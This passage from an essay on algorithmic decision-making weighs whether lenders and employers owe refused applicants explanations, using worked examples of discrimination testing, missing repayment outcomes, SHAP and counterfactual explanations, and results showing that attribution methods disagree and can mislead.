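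Consistency could equally mean demanding more of loan officers, so the comparison alone does not justify demanding less of models. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard, arguing that some kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Repair is a plausible example. Knowing how a model's parts produced a fault helps a developer fix it, while a bank could do little with a similar account of an officer's brain.

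Another possible ground is scale. A prejudiced officer harms only the applicants that officer sees, whereas a fault in the bank's model can affect everyone who applies. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court also binds millions, and that high stakes justify strict standards for any decision-maker. In practice they concede much of the point, because more is usually at stake when a model decides for a whole bank than when one officer decides.

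In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) suggests that people could rely on some opaque AI in the same way that patients reasonably rely on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training. But another doctor can follow that reasoning and object to it. Ross accepts that, with a very complex model, there may be nobody who understands what each piece of data contributed.

Peters denies that people and models are equally opaque. When people from the switched-photograph experiment later chose again between the same faces, they kept choosing the one they had defended. In another study, people rated a political statement, and experimenters then led some to believe they had endorsed the opposite view. Many adopted that view and still held it a week later, especially if they had argued for it. Giving a reason seems to commit people to it. A recruiter who rejects a CV for lack of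 relevant experience will face criticism if she ignores experience in the next case, so she tends to act on the reason she gave.

A program that explains another model's output has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines one that attributes a prediction of reoffending to a prisoner's age when the model used ethnicity. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer intervenes.

This evidence concerns what people do after they explain a decision, so it gives the next candidate some reason to rely on the recruiter's words. The candidate she has just rejected may still have received an invented reason. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than models, and knew of no study comparing how well people's explanations and models' explanations predict later decisions. A bank can also hold itself to what it tells applicants. If it says that recent defaults matter most,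 it can test whether that is true of its model and change the model if it is not.

Language models complicate the contrast because each word they write depends on the text before it, so reasons written before a score may influence that score. But when an employer's software scores each CV separately, nothing carries over from one candidate to the next.

### Testing for discrimination

A model is in one respect easier to investigate than a person, because an investigator can run it again. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argued in 2018 that, with suitable record-keeping and access, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. To learn whether a loan officer would have approved the same application from a man, an investigator would need the officer to forget the first decision. With a model, the investigator can change the applicant's sex and compare the outputs,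 without having to read the model's parameters.

The employer with 400 CVs could have the software score each one twice, once under a typically male name and once under a typically female name. Because the software picks at random among likely fragments of text, the same CV can receive slightly different scores, so the employer should repeat the test and compare averages. If the CVs average three points lower under female names, the employer has found unequal treatment, even if nobody can explain where in the model it arises.

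A test that changes one entry in an application can miss discrimination through other entries. Ross gives the example of a model that combines postcode and university in a way that amounts to a judgement based on race. Investigators can look for this by comparing results between groups, provided they know which group each applicant belongs to, but they must then decide which results ought to be equal. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 60, so it would make no errors in either group but its approval rates would be unequal. To equalise them, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would default. Testing can measure differences in both error rates and approval rates, but which difference matters is a moral and legal question. US credit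 rules have dropped liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent.

### The people who were refused

The main difficulty for outcome testing in credit and hiring is that refused applicants produce no outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, which approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 default, a rate of 5 per cent. The lender does not know how many of the other 400 would have repaid. Here are two possibilities:

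| | 300 of the refused would have repaid | 100 of the refused would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 570 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 300 | 100 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 100 | 300 |
| Predictions that were correct | 67% | 87% |

The lender observes only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Its model rejects about a third of the applicants who would repay in one case and about 15 per cent in the other. If the lender trains its next model only on the 600 loans it made, that model will have no direct evidence about the rejected applicants either.

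The same gap can hide discrimination. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and the lender approves 300 women and 300 men, and 15 borrowers in each group default. Approval and default rates are the same for both groups. But if 150 of the refused women and only 50 of the refused men would have repaid, the lender has turned away about 34 per cent of creditworthy women and 15 per cent of creditworthy men.

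Employers usually know even less. An employer who receives 400 CVs for one post learns only how the person hired performs, and may judge that performance by a manager's rating, which can also be biased. Babic and colleagues describe a similar measurement problem. A hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients first, but illness is harder to identify in Black patients, so the hospital passes over some of the people the rule was meant to help. Its decisions would look correct if it checked them against the same faulty measure of sickness.

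### Recovering the missing outcomes

Approving some refused applicants at random comes closest to a medical trial. Suppose the lender lends to 40 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen by lot. About 30 should repay if 300 of the 400 would have, and about 10 if only 100 would have. The margin of error is around 13 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these two cases but too large to distinguish a repayment rate of 75 per cent from one of 65 per cent.

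The lender has to pay for this information. Suppose it earns 1,000 euros on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 5,000 on each default. Its 600 ordinary loans then earn 420,000 euros. If 10 of the 40 test borrowers repay, the test loses 140,000 euros, a third of that profit. If 30 repay, it still loses 20,000. The lender breaks even only when five in six borrowers repay, so refusing a group in which three-quarters would repay can make commercial sense. The test becomes profitable only if it helps the lender identify which people in the group would repay.

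Default also harms borrowers, who face debt collection and a damaged credit record. The lender can reduce the harm by sampling only people who narrowly missed approval, but then it learns nothing about those it rates worst. An employer can run a cheaper test by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants, although an interview is a poor substitute for seeing someone do the job.

Comparing outcomes across lenders costs less. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and credit bureaus may have records of whether they repaid. But these people are not typical of everyone the first lender refused, since the second lender may have had a good reason to approve them. The second lender may have charged more interest, which makes default more likely. Someone must also obtain and link personal financial records, which means some loss of privacy.

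A bank can make a better comparison if it assigns applications at random to loan officers who differ in strictness. Suppose one officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, with 30 defaults, and another approves 800 of a similar 1,000, with 90 defaults. If the second would approve everyone the first would, the 200 extra loans led to 60 defaults, so 70 per cent of these borderline applicants repaid. The bank still learns nothing about the 200 applicants whom both officers would refuse. The method also requires officers who disagree, so a bank that replaces them all with one model loses this evidence. If competing lenders buy the same model, comparing lenders becomes less informative too.

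Audit studies do not use outcomes. Researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ in one trait, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnicity, and count the invitations to interview. They do not need the employer's cooperation, so they can study a system that is both complex and secret. But the studies measure whether the employer treats similar people differently, so an employer that wrongly rejected everyone would pass. They also miss discrimination based on any trait the researchers did not vary. Employers spend time on applicants who do not exist, and false loan applications may be illegal. The bias audits that some laws require for hiring tools avoid this deception by using data from the employer or vendor, but they need its cooperation.

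### One applicant's case

The loan applicant who earns 900 euros a month received a score of 0.8. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 80 of every 100 people with that score would default and 20 would repay. Testing the model's overall accuracy cannot show which group she is in. The bank may also be unable to check whether the 0.8 is accurate, because it refuses everyone who scores above 0.6. Unless it has approved some of them at random, its evidence about such applicants comes from other lenders or from loans it made under an older policy.

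Choosing an error rate is as hard for her as for Hatherley's patients. The model might misjudge 4 per cent of people with stable jobs and 12 per cent of people who earn less than 1,000 euros, and she belongs to both groups. A rate for people with both features would be more relevant, but each added feature leaves fewer past cases for calculating the rate.

The bank can also test her decision individually, without looking inside the model. It can rerun her application without the two recent defaults and see whether the score falls below 0.6, which shows whether they made the difference. But someone must first have a reason to run the test. If the defaults belong to someone else with the same name, nobody will find that reason in the bank's accuracy figures. The model may have assessed the file it received correctly, and because the bank refused the loan, there will be no repayment to reveal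 the mistake.

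## Whether people are owed an explanation

An applicant whose file contains another person's defaults needs to know that defaults counted against her so that she can point out the mistake. A bank could try to make this unnecessary by catching such mistakes itself. Several philosophers make the stronger claim that the bank owes applicants an explanation even if its decision was accurate and fair.

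### Four arguments for a duty

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what crime he has supposedly committed. He cannot obey rules that nobody has told him, and he cannot show that he kept them. Vredenburgh calls what he lacks informed self-advocacy. It includes having some influence over an institution's rules, being able to plan so as to meet them, and being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The argument runs as follows:

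1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque rules threaten that interest, whether software or officials apply them.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

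Private firms count if they distribute something people can hardly do without, so the right can apply to lenders and employers.

Vredenburgh supports the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with so little evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would also have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant to the job.

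To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh asks institutions only to describe their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them and say what usually helps people to meet them. They would not have to reconstruct how a particular result came about. Much of what Vredenburgh calls explanation is therefore closer to justification, because it concerns why a rule is appropriate. People could also consult experts for free, like the caseworkers whom welfare claimants in Indiana could once phone. After the state automated part of its system, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which form or signature was missing.

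Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, concentrates on planning:

1. A system is opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results.
2. People who do not know the causes of a result do not know how to affect or predict it.
3. If the result could change their lives, this ignorance undermines their autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.
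4. Autonomy matters morally.
5. Therefore opacity in life-changing decisions is morally objectionable, even when the system is reliable and fair.

Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It chooses better than any human panel, people trust it, and rejected candidates can ask for a second assessment by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, or whether the career is worth the sacrifices it would require. Tests of GOV-1's accuracy or fairness would not reveal this obstacle to planning her career.

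On Vaassen's account, something causes a result if changing it, while keeping everything else fixed, changes the result or its probability. The student therefore needs to know the patterns that hold across many applicants, such as that candidates without a degree almost never succeed, but she does not need access to the program's code. A detail that raises the chances of a few people by 0.02 per cent would be useless to her.

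A third argument concerns how the decision-maker reached the decision. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. In outline:

1. Anyone who decides an important matter about a person owes that person proper consideration of the evidence and of what to do in light of it.
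2. Someone who relies on an opaque system may be unable to give that consideration.
3. Therefore there is a weighty moral reason against using such a system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Decision-makers have duties about the accuracy of their evidence, the evidence they ignore, and the evidence that is wrong to use at all. A bank that cannot tell whether its model relied on an applicant's ethnicity cannot be sure it has met these duties. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) makes a related point about the person who approves the output. A loan officer who can give no reason for a decision except that the system recommended it is acting as an instrument of the system.

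Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues from respect:

1. People are entitled to recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent.
2. In at least some high-stakes decisions, this requires someone to take responsibility for the judgement while appreciating what it means for the particular person's life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and neither does a person who merely reports its output.
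4. Therefore people have a right to a human decision in those cases, even if the AI would have decided correctly.

Susienka is thinking mainly of judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people in front of them. She adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them, because probability gives no information about any individual case. This claim about probability goes too far, since a default probability of 0.8 is relevant to whether one applicant will repay, and an experienced loan officer also relies on what happened with similar borrowers. Susienka's argument is more convincing as a claim about responsibility, which does not depend on rejecting statistics.

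### A correct refusal that nobody could have avoided

Suppose a widow lives on a fixed pension of 900 euros a month and asks a bank for 20,000 euros to replace her roof. The bank refuses and gives no reason. Her file is correct, the bank's model is reliable and treats groups alike, and she would have defaulted. A smaller loan would not pay for the roof, and nothing she could do now or could have done earlier would change the decision.

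Vaassen's argument is much weaker here, because the widow has no way of affecting the outcome that opacity could hide from her. She can still benefit from predicting future decisions. If she knew that lenders with similar criteria would refuse her too, she could stop applying and look for a grant or sell the house. But the bank could give her most of this benefit without explaining its decision, by telling her that nothing she could change would alter it.

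The planning part of Vredenburgh's argument weakens in the same way, but the part about mistakes does not. The widow has no mistake to correct, but she cannot know this until she learns what the bank relied on. The bank cannot always know it either, so it cannot send explanations only to the applicants who need them. A rule that protects people with errors in their files therefore covers her too. She would have a right to an explanation, although it is hard to say what she would lose here if the bank ignored that right.

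Influence over the rules matters to her more directly. If she learns that the bank ignores the value of a house she owns outright, she can argue, perhaps through a consumer group, that the bank should count it. A correct prediction that she would default does not settle whether it should. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a paper by Seth Lazar, who similarly holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. The bank could meet this demand by publishing its lending criteria, without writing to her.

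The arguments from consideration and respect apply fully to the widow, since they do not depend on what she could do with an explanation. But neither directly shows that the bank owes her an explanation. If the bank owes her proper consideration, it must understand its model well enough to know what it is doing, but it could do that without telling her anything. If it owes her a human decision, an automatic letter would not be enough even if it listed accurate reasons, while a loan officer who reads her file, takes responsibility and tells her the result in person may have done enough.

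A further argument, based on consent, does support giving the widow an explanation. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge reject the idea that informed consent is complete once someone has agreed to the use of their data. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* applies this to lending, treating an explanation after the decision as the step that completes the applicant's consent. But by then the bank has used the widow's data, and she can no longer withhold it. An explanation could inform her next application, though a clear description before she applied would have served her consent better.

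### Whether something else would serve people better

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They examine several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a single bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level account of a whole system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get people what they need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

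The rarity of mistaken refusals alone cannot settle whether people are owed an explanation, because nobody knows in advance which refusals are mistaken. Suppose that 4 of a bank's 400 refusals rest on another person's debts. To reach those four people, the bank has to write to all 400, which may still be worthwhile if letters cost little. A stronger objection is that the bank could instead send each applicant a copy of her file. An applicant refused over someone else's debts would then see the unfamiliar default without being told how the model used it. An explanation would also tell her which of perhaps a hundred entries to check first, but this is a smaller benefit than defenders of a right to explanation usually claim.

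Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation single out automated decisions without good reason. This objection does not apply to Vredenburgh's right, which covers any institution that people cannot reasonably avoid. It also does not apply to a proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) for a "right to reasons" in Britain, which would cover every adverse credit decision, whether made by a person, a machine or both.

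Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, ask whether a right to better decisions should replace the right to an explanation. The suggestion has force because an explanation does not by itself change a decision. Vredenburgh concedes that someone who learns why the state refused her benefits still needs an appeals process to overturn the refusal. But the claimant also needs to know the reasons in order to judge whether an appeal is worth making. A right to contest a decision and a right to know its grounds are therefore more useful together.

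Other philosophers think that people are owed a justification and so don't need to know how the model works. They point out that models often rely on proxies. A medical system might recommend palliative care to a cancer patient partly because of his ethnicity, when the recommendation is right because he would rather enjoy food with his community than live longer with a sore mouth. Telling him how each treatment fits his priorities would help him decide, whereas telling him that ethnicity affected the output would not.

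In the loan case, a justification can hide unfairness. Suppose a bank's model refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and a second program writes a letter justifying the refusal by saying that his score is below 720. White applicants in similar circumstances need only 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each applicant's letter looks sound on its own. Defenders of justification reply that auditors can compare the letters and find the inconsistency. They add that a true account of one decision might not reveal the pattern either. This second point doesn't always hold, because if someone reruns the application with only the applicant's race changed and gets a different result, that single case shows that race made a difference.

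The argument also assumes that a person makes the final decision and will reject a recommendation that has no good justification. If so, how the model reached its output matters less, because the applicant has to satisfy the person. But nobody reviews a CV that the model ranks 310th, and a busy loan officer may accept whatever the model recommends.

Even a sound justification can leave a mistake hidden. If the second program cites low income to justify refusing the applicant with someone else's defaults in her file, she has no reason to check the rest of the file, because she knows her income is low. If the defaults were what took her score above the threshold, only an account of what actually determined the model's output would lead her to the error. Unlike the patient, who needs a justification more than an explanation, this applicant needs an explanation because the model's inputs are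 wrong.

It may be hard to explain a decision truthfully when a model has discovered its own criteria. A lender that refuses anyone with debts above 45 per cent of income can state its rule exactly. GOV-1 has no such rule. It relies on thousands of weak patterns, and a short summary of them will be partly false. Vaassen worries that if institutions may use only systems whose reasons ordinary people can follow, they will give up reliable patterns that are too intricate to explain. Vredenburgh argues that an institution distributing harms or things people are entitled to should not use a process that gives them no chance to understand how to meet its rules, but that a more abstract explanation can be enough when it distributes other benefits.

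Vredenburgh uses the same distinction to defend stricter duties in credit than in hiring, arguing that a single loan decision usually matters more than a single job application. That is plausible when employers judge independently, but less so if many of them buy the same screening tool, because one fault can then shut someone out of a whole field of work, as may have happened to Behm.

In *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, Lara (2025) accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues for some flexibility in how much transparency to demand.

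### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Most of these arguments assume that people can use what they learn. Vredenburgh supports this with the example of an Australian government program for identifying people who had been overpaid benefits. The program averaged each person's yearly income across the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the rest of the year would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she was entitled to benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the program had processed their own records.

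This example is unusually favourable because the method was one line of arithmetic, and anyone with irregular earnings could see what was wrong with it. The example also includes no comparison between people who knew the method and similar people who did not, so it cannot show how many more errors the first group corrected.

*A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* reports evidence that the public wants a right to an explanation when a lender turns down an application. That matters to lawmakers, but people who want an explanation may still be unable to use it. Vaassen cites experiments in which plausible explanations increased people's trust in a decision or outcome. Two of the three studies cited concern recommender systems, such as programs that suggest films, where a bad result does little harm, and they do not show how people respond to being refused a mortgage.

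More trust is an improvement if the decision was right and the explanation true, but it may also stop a person from appealing a wrong decision. Vaassen acknowledges evidence that transparency can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability. Vredenburgh mentions the related danger that a simplified account will give people an illusion of understanding.

An experiment could distinguish these effects by including false explanations as well as true ones. Researchers could give volunteers loan files, some with planted errors, and randomly send each volunteer one of three letters: a bare refusal, a refusal with the true reasons, or a refusal with plausible but false reasons. If true reasons help, volunteers who receive them should contest more of the mistaken refusals without contesting more of the correct ones. If false reasons increase trust as much as true ones do, then greater trust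 doesn't show that volunteers understood the decision.

Such an effect would be much easier to detect in a simulation than at a bank. Suppose 10 per cent of wrongly refused people contest a bare refusal and 20 per cent contest one that comes with true reasons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 wrongly refused people in each group. At a bank, if one refusal in twenty is mistaken, that means about 4,000 refusals per group, and somebody would have to identify the mistakes independently. But volunteers in a simulation are not short of money or ashamed of their debts, so they may read the letters more carefully than real applicants would.

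Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to appealing. According to the lawsuit over nH Predict, very few patients appealed, although most appeals succeeded. Some patients may not have known that they had good grounds, but others were probably too ill or too tired to fight an insurer. A clearer letter would help only the first group, and Vredenburgh's free advocates would probably do more for the second.

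### Gaming

People who know what a system rewards may supply it without becoming better borrowers or employees. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists this among the barriers to a right to make institutions reveal how a model works internally. In Vaassen's example, word gets out that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, and students then join to improve their chances rather than to learn to argue. Membership becomes a weaker sign of ability, and the clubs may get worse at teaching it.

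Revealing a hiring criterion can make it much less useful. Suppose 100 of the 400 people who apply for a job would do it well, and the employer's model favours CVs that mention project management. The phrase appears on 60 of the 100 good candidates' CVs and on 60 of the other 300, so half of the people who use it are good candidates. The employer reveals the criterion, and half of those who had left the phrase out add it next time. It now appears on 80 good candidates' CVs and 180 others. Only 31 per cent of the people who use it are now good candidates, not much better than the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random.

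Vredenburgh replies that institutions should tell people what causes the result the institution wants, such as repayment, and not which proxies the model uses. Someone who follows that advice becomes a better borrower. But if the model relies on proxies instead of those causes, the applicant may still not get a loan, which leaves Vaassen's complaint unanswered.

Secrecy does not stop all applicants equally from gaming a system, since those who can pay a coach, or who know someone at the company, may learn the criteria anyway. Disclosure is also unfair, because some people can more easily acquire what the system rewards. Vaassen suggests that if GOV-1 favoured graduates of expensive private universities, keeping this secret might be justifiable. But secrecy would also hide the practice from anyone who wanted to object to it.

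The objection that people will game the system is much stronger against publishing criteria in advance than against giving reasons after a refusal. The widow cannot game the system, because nothing she could do would change the result. An applicant who learns that two defaults counted against her cannot remove them from a credit bureau's records unless they are wrong, in which case the bank should want them removed. The phrase on the CV is different, because it is easy to add and the employer may never check whether it is true.

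## Explaining a decision by its inputs and outputs

A lender can explain a refusal in two ways by rerunning its model with some of the applicant's entries changed and comparing the outputs. Feature attribution uses these comparisons to assign each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Both can be accurate and still leave the lender much choice about what to tell the applicant.

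### Dividing the blame

Suppose a lender refuses applicants only if they both owe more than half of their credit card limit and have missed a payment. The lender refuses an applicant for whom both are true. How much of the refusal is due to each fact?

The usual answer relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The calculation starts from another applicant, chosen for comparison. It switches that person's factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. Because the order of the switches can matter, it averages over every possible order. The share of factor i is

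φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share of the output that factor i receives.
- n is the number of factors, here two.
- S is a set of factors that does not include i, and may be empty. |S| is the number of factors in it, and Σ means adding up the results for every such set.
- v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's values. Here 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.
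- S ∪ {i} is the set S with i added, so the second bracket is the effect of switching factor i.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

If the comparison applicant has low card use and no missed payment, adding the missed payment first changes nothing, but adding it after high card use turns an approval into a refusal. The missed payment's share of the refusal is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the same calculation gives card use the other half. If the comparison applicant already has high card use, adding the missed payment causes the refusal in either order, so its share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

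| Comparison applicant | Share of card use | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use, no missed payment | ½ | ½ |
| High card use, no missed payment | 0 | 1 |
| Low card use, one missed payment | 1 | 0 |

Each row correctly explains why the lender refused this applicant but not a particular other person. That other person differs from row to row, so a lender that chooses the comparison also chooses which reason it gives.

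SHAP, a widely used attribution tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, usually compares the applicant with a whole group and averages the results. Someone still has to choose the group, though that choice is less obvious. Suppose the group is 100 approved applicants, of whom 60 have neither problem, 30 have only high card use and 10 have only a missed payment. The missed payment gets 0.6 × ½ + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6 of the blame, and card use gets 0.4. If 10 had only high card use and 30 had only a missed payment, card use would get 0.6 and come first, even though the lender's rule and the applicant's file were the same. American credit rules accept more than one comparison group, but a lender could limit its own choice by fixing the group before it sees an application and describing it in the letter.

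The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so SHAP normally estimates the shares from a sample.

### Searching for the smallest change

Two counterfactual explanations can both be true for the same applicant: "If you had owed no more than half of your card limit, we would have approved the loan" and "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving people statements like these to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The EU's highest court has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be a sufficient explanation.

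They treat the task as a search for the application that is closest to the real one but gets the desired output. A program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the application has changed. λ sets how heavily the search penalises a gap between f(x′) and y′, and the program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

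The difficulty is in the distance, because it has to compare percentages of a card limit with numbers of missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that factor usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all factors k. Here xₖ is the real value of factor k, x′ₖ is the changed value, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values for factor k from the middle value.

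Suppose the applicant owes 80 per cent of her card limit and has missed one payment. Among the lender's customers, the MAD is 15 percentage points for card use and one for missed payments. Reducing card use to 50 per cent is a change of 30 points, or a distance of 2. Removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, so the search returns the missed payment. Another lender applies the same rule, but its customers' card use varies more, with a MAD of 40 points. The distance for card use is then 0.75, so the search returns card use. At a lender where more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the formula cannot be used without adjustment.

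In an experiment with a small neural network, the choice of distance measure made a large difference to the explanation. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The researchers asked what would have to change for a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 to get an average prediction. When they measured distance without adjusting for how much each factor varies, the student would have had to be white, with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The MAD formula, which makes that adjustment, gave a student who could exist, who was white and had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 33.5. Both answers changed the student's race, which showed that the network used it.

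In the lending example, changing either factor is enough to reverse the refusal, so neither change is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar trade-off across five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons are short and informative but do not always exist, whereas sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally hard to compute.

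Which reason the applicant hears can matter more than whether it is true. Hearing about the missed payment helps her if the record is wrong. If the record is right, hearing about her card use helps her more, because that is the only fact she can change. This lender could easily mention both, but a lender that uses several hundred factors has to leave most of them out.

### Methods that disagree

Attribution tools also differ in how they calculate the shares. LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly changed copies of an application, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for those copies and uses the formula's coefficients as attributions. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly.

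Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists whose work involved tools that explain a model's predictions. Of these, 21 had often seen the tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another that it counted against refusal.

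The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of American defendants, which had only seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings of the factors that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 factors. But on images that the researchers had divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on about 95 per cent of the most important regions.

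Users had no settled way to choose between explanation methods that disagreed. In a separate survey of 25 people, 14 said they had met such disagreements in their work. Half of the 14 followed a personal rule, such as preferring a favourite method, and five did not know what to do. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent had no principled approach, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

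Two methods can disagree without either being wrong because, as with the comparison applicants, they may measure different things. A gradient shows the effect of a slight change, while SHAP compares the applicant with people who may be very different from her. But a loan officer who sees two different rankings may not know this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer setting how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the agreed explanation was faithful, since two methods can agree on the wrong factor.

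Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can get both tools to produce harmless-looking explanations for decisions that depend on race or gender. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore cannot rely on the lender's explanations and has to examine its decisions about real applicants.

### What an attribution cannot predict

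An explanation that attributes a refusal mostly to card use does not show that using the card less would help, though the applicant will probably assume it does. Suppose two models estimate the probability of default from card use alone, and both give 0.3 at 20 per cent use and 0.7 at 90 per cent. In the first model, the estimate rises steadily. In the second, it rises to 0.8 at 80 per cent and then falls. For an applicant at 90 per cent, compared with someone at 20 per cent, SHAP attributes an increase of 0.4 to card use under both models. But a small reduction in her card use would lower her estimate in the first model and raise it in the second.

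Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general proof. It covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output of the comparison group.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

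SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the comparison to the applicant. Suppose someone uses the shares from such a method to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The quality of their judgement depends on how reliably they recognise models in which the output rises and how reliably they recognise models in which it falls. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent for each. By the theorem, the two guaranteed rates cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so no way of reading the shares can guarantee a better result than guessing.

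The proof changes how the model treats inputs very different from the applicant's, while leaving its behaviour near hers the same. If the model is flexible enough to allow this, as neural networks normally are, any behaviour near her inputs is compatible with any share. A model that only adds up weighted inputs lacks this flexibility, so its shares do show the direction of each input's effect.

A method that isn't guaranteed to work for every possible model might still work for most real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one about credit approval. For each, they trained ten neural networks to similar accuracy, took 20 test cases and varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of these changes about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much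 better on tables of data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

Despite these results, the shares still correctly describe how the applicant differs from the comparison group, which may be all that someone wants to know if she cannot change anything. But they are a poor basis for advice, for which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. In their example, checking whether a model responds to any of ten inputs took roughly 20,000 runs, but a lender can check a single counterfactual with one run.

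*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that separate shares for each input can fail to represent even very simple functions when just one group of inputs is correlated, while shares for whole groups can succeed. This is a reason for a lender to give one share to late payments as a whole instead of separate shares to payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

### Assumptions about the applicant's life

A true statement about the model can also be bad advice because of facts outside the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines counterfactuals and the short lists of reasons that American lenders must send to people they refuse. Both select a few factors and leave out the rest.

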